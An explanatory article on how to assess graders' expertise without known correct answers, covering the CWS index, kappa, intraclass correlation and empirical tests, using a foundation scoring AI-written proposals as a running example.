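# Consistency and discrimination as measures of expertise without a gold standard

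## Why judge an expert without knowing the right answers?

Psychologists and statisticians have developed several ways to test an expert's judgment when nobody knows the right answers. The tests check whether the expert gives the same judgment when a case is repeated (consistency), whether the expert gives different judgments for different cases (discrimination), and how the expert's judgments compare with other people's. Researchers have tried such tests on physicians, auditors and air traffic controllers. Assessing the people who grade the work of AI systems now presents the same problem.

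Suppose a foundation has an AI system write forty research proposals on Alzheimer's disease and pays three neurologists to score each one from 0 to 100. One proposal gets 85, 60 and 30. The foundation could fund the study to find out who was right, but the results would take six years, and a sound proposal can still fail through bad luck. It has to choose this month, so it must judge whose scores to trust without knowing the outcome.

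In this field, each neurologist is called a grader and each proposal an item. The foundation lacks a gold standard, meaning an answer key or an outcome that people accept as correct. With one, it could quickly identify the best grader, but it would no longer need a grader. The foundation hired the neurologists because nobody knew which proposals were good, and for the same reason it has nothing to test them against.

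Many ordinary professions lack a gold standard for judging performance. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) give film reviews, instructors' grades and magistrates' sentences as examples in *Criteria for performance evaluation*. They also mention an opposing view, which they attribute to the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, that nobody can measure performance meaningfully until people have agreed on a gold standard. On that view, the performance of film critics and magistrates would go unmeasured. Research on expertise also involves circular reasoning, because to check whether a new test identifies experts, researchers must first decide who the experts are. Weiss and colleagues concede that this "seems unavoidable in the early stages of research".

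### Credentials, experience and reputation

When the right answers are unknown, people usually judge experts by their degrees, experience and reputation among colleagues instead of by their judgments. These are evidence of expertise, but indirect, since each is associated with good judgment in some fields and not in others.

Many researchers treat anyone with ten years in a job as an expert. Hoffman (2023), in *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*, traces this rule to studies of famous musicians and chess players, and points out that ten years was an average. Some people become experts sooner, while others reach a competent level and stay there for the rest of their careers. Hoffman recommends combining at least two, and ideally three, of five kinds of evidence: career interviews, professional standing, performance on familiar tasks, whom colleagues go to for help,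 and close study of what the person knows. That is sensible advice, but the foundation cannot measure performance in the usual way.

Experience also teaches people only when they get immediate and accurate feedback, and Larrick and Feiler note in *Expertise in Decision Making* that accurate feedback is possible only if the task is itself predictable. A weather forecaster finds out by the next day whether it rained, but a neurologist who has reviewed grant applications for twenty years has never seen what the rejected projects would have found.

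In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested directly how well reputation predicts performance. They ran six workshops with 123 experts from medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants privately rated themselves and everyone else in the room, from 0 to 10, on how well each person would answer factual questions about their own subject. They then answered five to ten such questions, for which the researchers had the correct answers.

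Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), even in groups of near-strangers who had heard about a minute of each person's career history. Colleagues' ratings also correlated with years of experience, at 0.49 to 0.84. The ratings were much more weakly related to accuracy. After the group had discussed the questions, the correlation between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.12, where a negative figure means that more highly rated people were more accurate. None of these six correlations was statistically significant.

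Reputation may still tell us something about performance. Five of the six correlations were in the expected direction, and a workshop of 13 to 25 people answering at most ten questions is too small to reveal a modest link. But the most admired person often did worse than the simple average of the group's answers, so relying on that person would have been a poor policy.

### The grader as a measuring instrument

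When we don't know the right answers, we can still examine the judgments themselves. *Who's the Best?* (2014) treats a judge as a measuring instrument and evaluates its discrimination, consistency and validity. A thermometer discriminates if it reads differently in ice water and hot tea, is consistent if it gives the same reading twice in the same ice water, and is valid if its reading is the actual temperature. We can check the first two with a cup of each liquid, but we can't check validity without knowing the actual temperature.

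Consistency and discrimination can both be checked without knowing the right answers, but an expert must show both. A grader can be consistent by scoring every proposal 70, or give different proposals different scores by choosing numbers at random. Faking both is harder, because a grader who gives different proposals different scores, and repeats those scores when grading the same proposals again, must be responding to something in the proposals or remembering the earlier scores. David Weiss and James Shanteau used this idea to build the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). The index divides a grader's discrimination by the grader's inconsistency. A high result doesn't prove that the grader is judging merit, since someone who scored proposals by their length would also do well on both measures.

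Trained people vary considerably in how consistently they repeat their judgments. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1998 experiment in which Skånér, Strender and Bring asked 27 general practitioners to estimate the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases based on real patients. Five of the cases appeared twice. The doctor's two estimates differed by no more than 10 percentage points in 62% of the repeats, by 11 to 20 points in 25%, and by more than 20 points in 13%. These differences can be calculated without knowing which patients had heart failure. Mellers and colleagues call consistency and discrimination "silver standards", for use where no gold standard exists.

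### Einhorn's necessary conditions

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn set out the general argument in a 1974 paper on the necessary conditions of expert judgment. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009), which presents a mathematical model of agreement between judges, summarizes his conditions. An expert should be reliable, giving much the same judgment to the same case. Experts in one field should also agree with each other. They should pick out the same cues, meaning the pieces of information in a case that bear on the verdict, group them in the same way, and weight and combine them similarly.

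Disagreement is a sign of error even when nobody knows the right answers. The two neurologists' scores for Proposal 17, 85 and 30, are 55 points apart, so whatever the proposal's real merit, at least one score is off by 27.5 points or more. When two graders give different yes-or-no verdicts on an item, exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of items on which they disagree. Two neurologists who disagree on 40% of the proposals therefore cannot both be right 90% of the time. The same rule applies when one grader judges the same items twice. A neurologist who reverses 30% of the verdicts on a second reading has an average error rate of at least 15% across the two readings.

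The reverse does not hold, because two graders who agree on every proposal may both be right or both be wrong every time. Passing a test of consistency is a necessary condition of expertise but not a sufficient one, since every expert passes but some non-experts may too. Every good surgeon has steady hands, but so do many watchmakers, so a hospital can turn away an applicant whose hands shake but cannot appoint one just because their hands are steady. Weiss and colleagues say that a person who does the task well will get a high score on their CWS index, but that a high score does not guarantee that the person did the task correctly. How useful such a test is in practice depends on how many people pass it and are still wrong, which only data can show.

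Weiss and Shanteau reject Einhorn's conditions about agreement between judges. According to Broomell and Budescu, they hold that agreement with other experts is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise. The arithmetic above supports the claim that it isn't necessary, because it gives the minimum number of errors a pair must have made together but not how many each person made. An excellent neurologist who works with two poor ones will often disagree with them, and nearly all of the mistakes may be theirs. Agreement with colleagues is necessary only if the colleagues are experts too, which is what the foundation was trying to find out. Consistency with oneself is easier to defend as a condition, since both readings come from the same person, but a grader can still have a good reason to change a verdict, such as having learned something in between.

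In Einhorn's own example, pathologists reading biopsy slides differed greatly in how they weighted what they saw. Either some of them were not experts or the condition about weights was too strict, and Broomell and Budescu take the second view. When the cues in a case tend to rise and fall together, two judges can weight them quite differently and still arrive at similar scores.

Their test of the model had 16 fantasy-baseball enthusiasts estimate the value of players from a few statistics. In the group whose statistics correlated most strongly with one another (0.74 on average), the enthusiasts' estimates correlated at 0.88. In the group whose statistics correlated least (0.27), the estimates correlated at 0.61. These numbers are rough because each group had only three to five people, and the groups differed in other ways, but they fit the model's prediction that agreement depends heavily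 on the material. The neurologists' high agreement might likewise come from a batch of proposals in which the good ones are good in every respect.

### Reliability, validity and agreement

The foundation's case can serve to define the terms that researchers use for all this.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How far scores reproduce themselves, whether or not they are correct | A second round of scoring puts the forty proposals in nearly the same order |
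| Validity | How far scores reflect the quality the foundation wants to measure | Proposals with high scores turn out to work more often than those with low scores |
| Agreement within one grader | How closely one person's judgments of the same item match | A neurologist gives proposal 17 a score of 60 in March and 62 in May |
| Agreement between graders | How closely different people's judgments of the same item match | Two neurologists both call proposal 9 promising |
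| Consensus | The average or majority judgment of a group, as a substitute for the correct answer | The foundation averages 85, 60 and 30 and treats 58 as the right score |
| Sensitivity | The share of truly positive items that a grader marks positive | Ten proposals would work, and a neurologist marks seven of them promising: 70% |
| Specificity | The share of truly negative items that a grader marks negative | Thirty would fail, and the neurologist marks 27 of them unpromising: 90% |

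Sensitivity and specificity describe validity, but calculating them directly requires a gold standard. Agreement can be calculated from the scores alone, so people often report it in place of validity. James (2026) warns against this substitution in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for researchers who work with language data. Graders can agree closely because their guidelines are crude or biased, and they can disagree because an item is ambiguous. If the foundation told its neurologists to give 80 points to any proposal with a control group, agreement would rise sharply, but the scores would reflect merit less well than before.

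Consensus has a similar weakness. Groups often get close to the truth, but Weiss and colleagues point out that people may also agree on poor answers. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined expert panels whose forecasts researchers could later check against outcomes, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict the panel's performance.

Another problem with raw agreement is that some of it is luck. Suppose two graders sort 100 proposals into promising and unpromising, and each calls 20 promising. Both call the same 10 promising and the same 70 unpromising, so they agree on 80 of the 100. But two people who each picked 20 proposals at random would both say "promising" about 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both say "unpromising" about 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree about 68% of the time without using any judgment.

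Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. James gives the formula as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each grader uses each category. Here κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. The two graders have covered a bit more than a third of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means that the graders disagree systematically.

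Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the graders. If each grader had called 50 of the 100 proposals promising, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. A foundation that compares kappas from two batches of proposals should therefore check how lopsided each batch was. Kappa still measures only reliability, so two graders who share a misconception can reach a kappa of 1.

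### Repeating items or comparing graders

Tests that don't need a gold standard fall into two families, according to the data they use. The first uses a single grader's repeated judgments. The foundation puts ten of the forty proposals back into a neurologist's pile unannounced, then compares how much the scores vary across different proposals with how much the two scores for the same proposal differ. The CWS index is the main example of this kind of test, and it can rate a neurologist without any scores from colleagues.

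The others compare several graders who have judged the same items, and need no repeated judgments. A latent-class model treats the true category of each item as hidden, and estimates it together with each grader's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the graders. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reviewed methods for medical data that contain classification errors, and reported that researchers can estimate sensitivity and specificity from such data under certain conditions. The foundation would then have an estimate of how often each neurologist is wrong, which repeated scoring alone cannot supply. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the model's assumptions, above all that the neurologists do not tend to make the same mistakes.

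## How do consistency and discrimination combine into one number?

Written as a formula, Weiss and Shanteau's index is

CWS index = discrimination / inconsistency

The C in the name stands for the statistician William Cochran, who had earlier proposed a ratio of this kind for comparing response instruments, as Weiss and colleagues mention in a footnote.

Weiss and Shanteau deliberately left open how to measure the two halves. For numerical scores the usual choice comes from analysis of variance, a standard method for splitting the variation in a set of numbers according to its source. Suppose a grader scores n items k times each. Call the grader's average score for one item M, and the average of all the grader's scores G. Then

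Discrimination = k × (sum over items of (M − G)²) / (n − 1)

Inconsistency = (sum over all scores of (score − M)²) / (n × (k − 1))

Statisticians call the numerator the mean square between items, which measures how far apart the item averages are. They call the denominator the mean square between repeats, which measures how far repeated scores are from their own item's average.

### Three graders, four answers

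Suppose the foundation tries out three graders on four AI-written answers to questions about Alzheimer's trials. Each grader scores every answer from 0 to 10, and scores it again some weeks later.

| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 2, 3 | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| Answer 2 | 4, 5 | 6, 6 | 9, 3 |
| Answer 3 | 7, 6 | 6, 7 | 4, 10 |
| Answer 4 | 9, 9 | 6, 6 | 7, 1 |

Grader A's averages for the four answers are 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 9, and the average of all eight scores is 5.625. A's discrimination is the sum of the squared distances between each answer's average and 5.625, multiplied by two because there were two readings, and divided by three, which is one less than the number of answers. This gives 15.46. For inconsistency, A's two scores for answer 1 each lie half a point from their average, so their squared distances add up to 0.5. Answers 2 and 3 also contribute 0.5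 each, and answer 4 contributes nothing. The total of 1.5, divided by four, gives an inconsistency of 0.375. A's index is 15.46 / 0.375, or about 41.

| Step | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for each answer | 2.5, 4.5, 6.5, 9 | 6, 6, 6.5, 6 | 5, 6, 7, 4 |
| Average of all scores | 5.625 | 6.125 | 5.5 |
| Squared distances between the two | 9.766, 1.266, 0.766, 11.391 | 0.016, 0.016, 0.141, 0.016 | 0.25, 0.25, 2.25, 2.25 |
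| Sum of those squares | 23.1875 | 0.1875 | 5 |
| Discrimination (sum × 2 / 3) | 15.46 | 0.125 | 3.33 |
| Squared distances of repeats, by answer | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0 | 18, 18, 18, 18 |
| Sum of those squares | 1.5 | 0.5 | 72 |
| Inconsistency (sum / 4) | 0.375 | 0.125 | 18 |
| CWS index | 41.2 | 1 | 0.19 |

Grader B gave a 6 seven times out of eight, so B has the lowest inconsistency of the three and would come first in a ranking by consistency alone. A ranking by discrimination alone would put C far ahead of B, even though C gave answer 4 a 7 and then a 1. Random scores also produce averages that differ between items, so noise raises discrimination, the numerator of the ratio. Dividing by inconsistency corrects for this, because pure noise adds the same amount on average to the numerator and the denominator, which leaves a ratio near 1.

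Subtracting inconsistency from discrimination would also remove the noise, but the difference depends on the units. If A's scores were all ten times as large, on a scale from 0 to 100, the difference between the two mean squares would grow from about 15 to about 1,508, while the ratio would stay at 41. The ratio also stays the same if a grader adds two points to every score, so a harsh grader and a lenient one can have the same index.

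Neither B's ratio of 1 nor C's ratio of 0.19 is evidence of skill, but the ratios hide a difference the foundation would want to know about. B barely reacts to the answers, while C reacts differently every time. B might improve if somebody explained how to use the whole scale. The two mean squares show this difference, so they are worth keeping next to the ratio.

Values of the index vary widely. In *Expertise-based ranking of experts*, Herowati, Ciptomulyono and colleagues (2017) report the figures for one doctor in the heart-failure experiment by Skånér and colleagues. For the five repeated cases, this doctor's pairs of probability estimates, in percent, were 96 and 96, 18 and 12, 94 and 91, 95 and 98, and 25 and 27. Discrimination was 3,365 and inconsistency was 5.8, so the index was 580. In a mental arithmetic experiment by Weiss and colleagues, students attempted 64 problems of each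 type, each problem twice. One of the most successful students had values between 3.2 and 41 on six types of problem, while one of the least successful had values between 1.0 and 2.4. The index has no maximum and no threshold for expertise.

### The F ratio and reliability

This fraction is the F ratio, which statisticians have long used to test whether several groups of measurements differ by more than chance would explain. Weiss and colleagues point this out and note that anyone can compute the index by entering the scores into a standard analysis-of-variance program, with each item as a group.

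The F ratio in turn leads to a measure of reliability. Think of each score as the sum of the grader's general level, an effect of the item, and a random error that is new at each reading. Call the variance of the item effects I and the variance of the errors E. When a grader scores an item k times, the average contains the whole item effect, but the errors partly cancel, so the variance of these averages is I + E/k. The formula for discrimination multiplies by k, which gives kI + E. Inconsistency estimates E alone. The ratio of the two expected values is therefore

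(kI + E) / E = 1 + k × I/E

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in single scores that comes from the items, I / (I + E). It is the standard measure of a single grader's reliability with numerical scores. A little algebra turns the F ratio into an estimate of it:

Intraclass correlation = (F − 1) / (F + k − 1)

With two readings, Grader A's 41.2 becomes 40.2 / 42.2, or about 0.95. Grader B's 1 becomes 0. Grader C's 0.19 becomes −0.69. The estimate is negative because C's two scores for the same answer differed more than one would expect from C's average scores for different answers. The heart-failure doctor's 580 becomes 0.997.

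For a given number of readings, the intraclass correlation rises whenever F rises, so the CWS index in its usual form ranks graders exactly as single-grader reliability does. Weiss and Shanteau's contribution was to argue that this old statistic is informative about expertise. The weaknesses psychologists have found in reliability coefficients also apply to the index.

The intraclass correlation is also easier to interpret than the index. If A had given answer 1 a 2 both times and answer 2 a 4 both times, with the other scores unchanged, the index would rise from 41 to 148, while the intraclass correlation would rise from 0.95 to 0.99. The smaller rise better reflects the effect of two one-point changes.

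Grader B shows why a reliability coefficient is different from plain agreement. B's two readings never differ by more than a point, so B agrees with B very well, and yet the reliability of B's scores is zero. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, drew this distinction for scores from different people: graders who give nearly everything the same rating can agree closely while the ratings have low reliability. (The Weiss of that article is a namesake of the Weiss in CWS.)

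The formula counts any difference between readings as inconsistency, including a change in general strictness, and this choice is debatable. A grader who gives 2, 4, 7 and 9 on the first reading and 3, 5, 8 and 10 on the second has an index of 39, although the only change was to add one point to every score. An analysis of variance that treats the reading as a separate source of variation would find no inconsistency. If the foundation only wants to pick the best ten proposals from a batch that each grader reads in one sitting, it can ignore such shifts. If it funds everything above 70, a grader who becomes more generous between March and May is a problem, and the ordinary formula is the right one.

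### Items, repeats and luck

The expression 1 + k × I/E depends on two things besides the grader's carefulness, one of which is the number of repeats, k. Grader A's ratio of item variance to error variance is about 20, so we expect an index of about 41 with two readings and about 81 with four, though A would be no better a grader. Converting the index to an intraclass correlation solves this problem because the formula takes k into account and gives 0.95 in both cases.

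The other is the variance of the items, which no conversion removes. If A had received four middling answers and scored them (4, 5), (5, 6), (6, 6) and (7, 6), the repeats would differ exactly as before, so inconsistency would still be 0.375. But the averages would be closer together, so discrimination would fall from 15.46 to 1.46 and the index from 41 to 3.9. If A then scored a fifth answer, a page of gibberish, 0 both times, the index would rise to 46, even though A would have shown almost no skill, since anybody can tell gibberish from an answer.

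The heart-failure doctor's index of 580 arose in a similar way. The doctor thought three of the five repeated patients were almost certain to have heart failure and the other two were unlikely to. Among the three likely patients alone, discrimination is 9.5 and inconsistency is 3, so the index is 3.2. The doctor separated likely from unlikely cases very consistently, but the data contain little evidence of finer distinctions. However, three patients is a tiny sample, and choosing them by the doctor's own estimates guarantees that those estimates span a narrow range.

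Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured how large this effect can be with an AI judge. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked short science answers against ten-point checklists and misjudged 4.72% of the checklist points. Zhu then simulated a judge with that error rate and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. The reliability coefficient rose from 0.01 when the answers were all about equally good to 0.68 when they ranged from very poor to very good.

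Zhu's coefficient, the Kuder-Richardson formula 20 (KR-20), compares the points of a checklist with each other rather than comparing repeated readings. It is closely related to the CWS index because it equals 1 − 1/F, where F is an F ratio that treats the checklist points as the repeats. The simulated judge's F rose from about 1 to about 3 while its accuracy stayed the same. In another pair of simulations, a judge that erred on 20% of the points scored 0.457 with a wide range of answers, and one that erred on 10% scored nearly the same, 0.451, with a narrower range.

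Graders should therefore be compared only on the same items, using the same scale, the same number of readings and a similar interval between readings. Weiss and colleagues likewise require that every candidate face essentially the same conditions. The I in the formula is the variance of the grader's own reactions, which depends on both the grader and the items, so when everyone scores the same items, differences in I come from the graders.

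A pass mark from one study therefore also does not apply to another. Zhu criticizes Choi and colleagues for concluding that an AI model cannot serve as a judge if its reliability is below 0.7, since reliability depends partly on the samples being scored. In the arithmetic experiment, the successful student had an index of 3.2 for multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and 15.6 for pairs of three-digit numbers, which are harder. Someone who saw only those two figures might conclude that the student had improved.

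Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the items next to any reliability ratio. The foundation cannot know the true spread in merit of its forty proposals, but it can choose test items that resemble the ones its graders will have to tell apart. If an AI system mostly writes competent proposals, a test that mixes brilliant ones with nonsense will make every neurologist look good. A test can also have too little spread. If the four answers in the example were equally good, B would have been right to give them all a 6, and A's steady preferences would have to come from something other than merit.

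Small samples also make the ratio imprecise. Under the usual assumptions (errors are independent, follow a bell curve, and have the same spread for every item), a 95% interval for A's underlying ratio runs from 41.2 / 9.98 to 41.2 × 15.1, or from about 4 to above 600. The two factors come from tables of the F distribution for four items and two readings. The interval corresponds to an intraclass correlation between 0.61 and 0.997. Grader B's interval runs from 0.1 to 15, which overlaps A's. Someone who wrote down random numbers would get a ratio above 6.6 about one time in twenty.

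Scoring more items narrows the interval considerably. With ten items scored twice, it runs from roughly a quarter of the observed ratio to four times as much, and with thirty items from roughly half to double. That is enough to separate an A from a B, but not to separate two good graders with confidence. An observed index of 40 would have an interval of about 19 to 84, which overlaps the interval of about 10 to 42 for an index of 20. This kind of test is therefore better suited to screening out poor graders than to picking the best of several good ones.

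The index is undefined when all the repeats are identical, because the formula then divides by zero. This happens easily with few items and a coarse scale, and it can happen routinely with AI judges. In a pilot by Zhu, an AI judge gave each of 20 responses the same score on both occasions. The intraclass correlation can still be defined in such cases if it is computed directly from the mean squares, as (discrimination − inconsistency) / (discrimination + (k − 1) × inconsistency). It is then 1 for a grader who repeats a varied set of scores exactly, but it is also undefined for a grader who gives everything a 6 both times.

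Zhu also doubts that running the same instruction again is much of a test of an AI judge, since this only measures the randomness in how the model generates text. Zhu suggests rewording the instruction and checking whether the verdicts change. With a human grader, the problem is instead that they remember the first score.

### Categories, rankings and pairwise comparisons

Weiss and Shanteau did not tie the index to mean squares, so versions of it can be computed from any response that people can repeat and measure. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues computed it from how far golfers' putts rolled, and Weiss, Shanteau and Harries (2006), in *People who judge people*, from the priorities that occupational therapy students assigned.

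Squaring is optional, even for numerical scores. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues say that an index could also be based on absolute differences. One could divide the average difference between the mean scores of different answers by the average difference between two readings of the same answer. Grader A then gets 3.58 / 0.75, or 4.8, while B gets 1 and C gets 0.28. The order is the same as before, but the gaps between the graders are smaller.

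The version with absolute differences is less sensitive to a single large error. If A had given answer 4 a 9 and then a 4, the usual index would have dropped from 41 to 2.1, about a twentieth of its value. The version with absolute differences would have dropped from 4.8 to 1.2, a quarter of its value. The choice between them depends on whether one large error is worse for the foundation than several small ones with the same total.

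For categories, the natural version turns out to be Cohen's kappa in another form. Suppose a neurologist sorts forty proposals into promising and unpromising, and does so again a month later. Inconsistency can be the share of proposals on which the verdict changed, 1 − Pₒ. For discrimination, take the share that would have changed if someone had shuffled the second set of verdicts among the proposals at random. That share is 1 − Pₑ, and it is large only if the neurologist uses both categories often. The ratio is

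(1 − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₒ) = 1 / (1 − κ)

A neurologist who calls 20 of the 40 proposals promising on each reading, and changes 4 verdicts between readings, has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and a kappa of 0.8. Another calls 38 promising on each reading but rejects a different two the second time. This neurologist also changes 4 verdicts, so the readings again agree on 90% of the proposals. But the ratio is only 0.095 / 0.1 = 0.95 and kappa is slightly below zero, because no proposal was rejected both times.

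Ranking removes differences in discrimination between graders. Anyone who ranks four answers without ties must use each place from 1 to 4 once, so the spread is the same for everybody and only consistency is left to measure. Kendall's W measures the agreement among several rankings, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. A simple transformation of W gives the average rank correlation between all pairs of raters, according to Real Statistics, a website on statistical methods. To measure one person's consistency, two rankings by that person can replace the rankings by two raters.

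Grader A's two sets of scores put the answers in the same order, so W is 1 even though the scores varied by a point or so. Grader C's two orders have a W of 0.2 and a rank correlation of −0.6. Grader B would have to make up an order for answers that B considers equal. If B remembered that order, B would look perfectly consistent, which is a reason to allow ties.

Herowati and colleagues developed a version for pairwise comparisons that needs no second judgment. They point out that it is hard to make a second judgment independent of the first, and that hiding repeats takes a lot of work. The heart-failure doctors, for example, assessed 45 patients, but only the ten estimates for the five repeated cases were used in the calculation. In Herowati and colleagues' method, the grader compares every pair of items and states a preference between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means indifference and higher values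 mean a stronger preference for the item named first.

In place of repeats, the method uses the logic of the preferences. If a grader prefers painting 1 to painting 3 by a certain amount, and painting 3 to painting 2 by another, the two amounts should add up to the grader's preference for painting 1 over painting 2. Writing p₁₂ for the preference for painting 1 over painting 2, the rule is

p₁₂ = p₁₃ + p₃₂ − 0.5

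Each additional painting gives another indirect estimate of the same preference. The differences between the direct judgment and the indirect estimates measure inconsistency, and the differences between the averages for different pairs measure discrimination.

Herowati and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for five experts judging four paintings. Expert 4 states a preference of 0.40 for painting 1 over painting 2, which slightly favors painting 2. But Expert 4's other comparisons imply 0.80 + 0.40 − 0.5 = 0.70 through painting 3 and 0.70 + 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.85 through painting 4, both favoring painting 1. Expert 3 states 0.90 for the same pair, and the indirect estimates are both 0.80. After a rescaling that keeps Expert 4's values between 0 and 1 without changing the ratio, Expert 4 has an index of 0.0919 / 0.0391, or 2.4. Expert 3 has an index of 0.1448 / 0.0028, or 52, the highest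 of the five.

Expert 2's inconsistency of 0.0021 is slightly lower than Expert 3's, but Expert 2 makes weaker distinctions and ranks second, with an index of 22. Ranking by consistency alone would put Expert 2 first.

The method suits small sets because it needs a comparison for every pair of items. Four items need six comparisons, seven need 21, and the foundation's forty proposals would need 780. Herowati and colleagues suggest a maximum of about seven items, give or take two. The confidence intervals for the ordinary index do not apply to this method, because the indirect estimates come from the grader's direct judgments, not from new observations.

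A more basic difference from repeated scoring is that the pairwise version tests whether a grader's preferences are consistent with one another at one time, but not whether the grader would have the same preferences next month. If a grader gave each painting an arbitrary number on first sight and derived every comparison from those numbers, the preferences would be perfectly consistent. The arbitrariness would show only if the grader judged the paintings again after forgetting the numbers.

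## Do people with a high CWS index turn out to be better judges?

Most of the evidence comes from the first decade of the 2000s. Early studies compared the index with people's job titles, which is a weak test. Later studies compared it with people's performance in air traffic simulators and with whether their answers were correct.

### Recognized experts and everyone else

In *Performance-based assessment of expertise*, Shanteau, Weiss and colleagues (2002) computed the index for three older studies of professionals. It separated groups of auditors with different levels of expertise, as the researchers had expected, and showed finer differences between subspecialties among livestock judges.

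In the study of personnel selection, the index was, oddly, more informative for irrelevant attributes of the job applicants than for relevant ones. This would make sense if novices react to things that experts have learned to ignore. An expert should give the same rating whatever the irrelevant attribute is, so a low index on that part of a test would indicate skill. But an analyst can read the index this way only after deciding which attributes are irrelevant, and deciding that is much of what the foundation pays its neurologists to do when they judge research proposals.

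Weiss and Shanteau's 2003 paper added medical data, including doctors' estimates of the probability of heart failure. Weiss and colleagues cite that paper as showing that experts have a higher index than novices. *Heart failure diagnosis in primary health care* (Skånér, Bring and colleagues, 2003), a related Swedish study, makes the medical evidence harder to interpret. In that study, 27 general practitioners, 22 cardiologists and 21 medical students estimated the probability of heart failure in 40 patients. Cardiologists had already diagnosed these patients with the help of echocardiography (heart ultrasound). The three groups were "strikingly similar" in how well they diagnosed, although individuals within each group differed considerably.

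These are probably the same general practitioners as in the heart-failure experiment described earlier, since there were 27 in both, and 40 patients with five repeats make 45 cases. If so, an index that ranked the cardiologists above the students would have measured something other than diagnostic accuracy. It would be more useful to compare each doctor's index with that doctor's own accuracy, which such data allow. But five repeated cases give a very rough index. Under the usual assumptions, its 95% interval runs from about a seventh to nine times the observed value.

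In a larger comparison, Williams, Haslam and Weiss (2008) asked 148 students on an introductory ergonomics course and 58 professionals from four occupations to read descriptions of workplaces and judge how likely the staff were to complain of disorders of the arm, shoulder or hand. The ergonomists had a higher CWS index than the other professionals and the students.

The results for occupational therapists were less clear. In *Identification of occupational therapy clinical expertise*, Rassafiani, Ziviani and colleagues (2009) divided therapists who treat children with cerebral palsy into a high-index group and a low-index group. The groups chose different treatments and made decisions differently, but did not differ significantly in length of experience or where they worked.

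All these comparisons are circular, because the analyst must already know who the experts are. If the index agrees with job titles, it may be measuring skill, or only habits that come with the job. Ergonomists who have all learned the same checklist will apply it consistently whether or not it predicts complaints. If the index disagrees with experience, as it did for the occupational therapists, either could be the poor measure. The foundation already has its neurologists' résumés, so a test that only reproduced them would be of little use.

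### Air traffic control

Simulated air traffic allows a better test because researchers can make the task harder, train people and count their mistakes. A controller handles the same traffic scenario more than once, and researchers measure something each time, such as how long aircraft take to cross the controller's sector of airspace.

Weiss and colleagues summarize the experiments that Shanteau, Friel, Thomas and Raacke published in 2005. The CWS index fell as the number of planes increased, and it rose over periods of training. It kept rising long after accidents and intrusion errors had stopped falling.

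That last result has two possible explanations. The index may have picked up real improvement that the error counts were too coarse to show. Experienced controllers make so few errors that counting them cannot separate the good from the excellent, but the index can still change when nobody makes a mistake. Or the trainees may have settled into a routine, which would make their times more repeatable without making the traffic any safer. Error counts close to zero can't distinguish between these explanations.

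High-fidelity simulations with professional air traffic controllers are more persuasive because they link the index to mistakes that matter on the job. A higher index went with fewer separation errors, which occur when a controller lets two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow.

The researchers also had some freedom in choosing what to measure. Weiss and colleagues write that time through the sector "eventually came to be recognized" as the best variable for computing the index. Anyone who tries several variables and keeps the one that behaves as expected will tend to overstate how well the method works. A new study that fixed the variable in advance would be more convincing. This is less of a worry for the foundation, because the graders' scores are the obvious variable to use.

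### Mental arithmetic and putting

The most direct way to test the index is to use a task with known answers, compute each person's index without using those answers, and then compare it with their accuracy. Weiss and colleagues did this in two experiments.

For the first, they recruited 20 students at a Los Angeles university and encouraged people who thought they were poor at math to apply. The students added and multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads. Each addition problem stayed on screen for three seconds and each multiplication problem for five, and students had 30 seconds to answer. They earned a bonus for answers within 5% of the correct one. The researchers ranked the students by their index, averaged over the six types of problem, and by accuracy, measured as their answers' average distance from the correct ones.

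The two rankings had a correlation of 0.46. Without one student whose index was far above everyone else's, it was 0.50.

The second experiment used 12 experienced golfers aged 18 to 22. After ten practice putts, each golfer made two rounds of 21 putts from nine starting points, which were 1.2, 1.4 or 1.5 meters from a taped X on a flat mat. The task was hard enough that only four putts in the whole experiment stopped on the X. The researchers computed the index from how far the ball rolled, ignoring its direction and the distance to the X. The golfers' ranking by this index correlated 0.68 with their ranking by how close their balls stopped to the X.

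The researchers also ranked people by how close they were to the consensus, which was the average answer to each arithmetic problem or the average distance the golfers hit the ball toward each target. This ranking did better than the index in both experiments, with correlations of 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.89 for putting.

Unlike the CWS index, consensus can reveal a constant bias. A golfer who hits every putt 20 centimeters too far will differ from the group's average, unless the others also hit too far.

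The arithmetic data contain a more favorable result for the index. The researchers also measured accuracy by the correlation between a student's answers and the correct ones. A student scores well on this measure by giving larger answers to problems with larger solutions, and isn't penalized for always being 10% too high. The ranking of students by this measure correlated 0.86 with their ranking by the index and 0.50 with their ranking by consensus.

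So how well the index works depends on how the foundation uses the graders' scores. The more relevant figure is 0.86 if it only ranks the proposals, and 0.46 if it funds everything above a fixed score.

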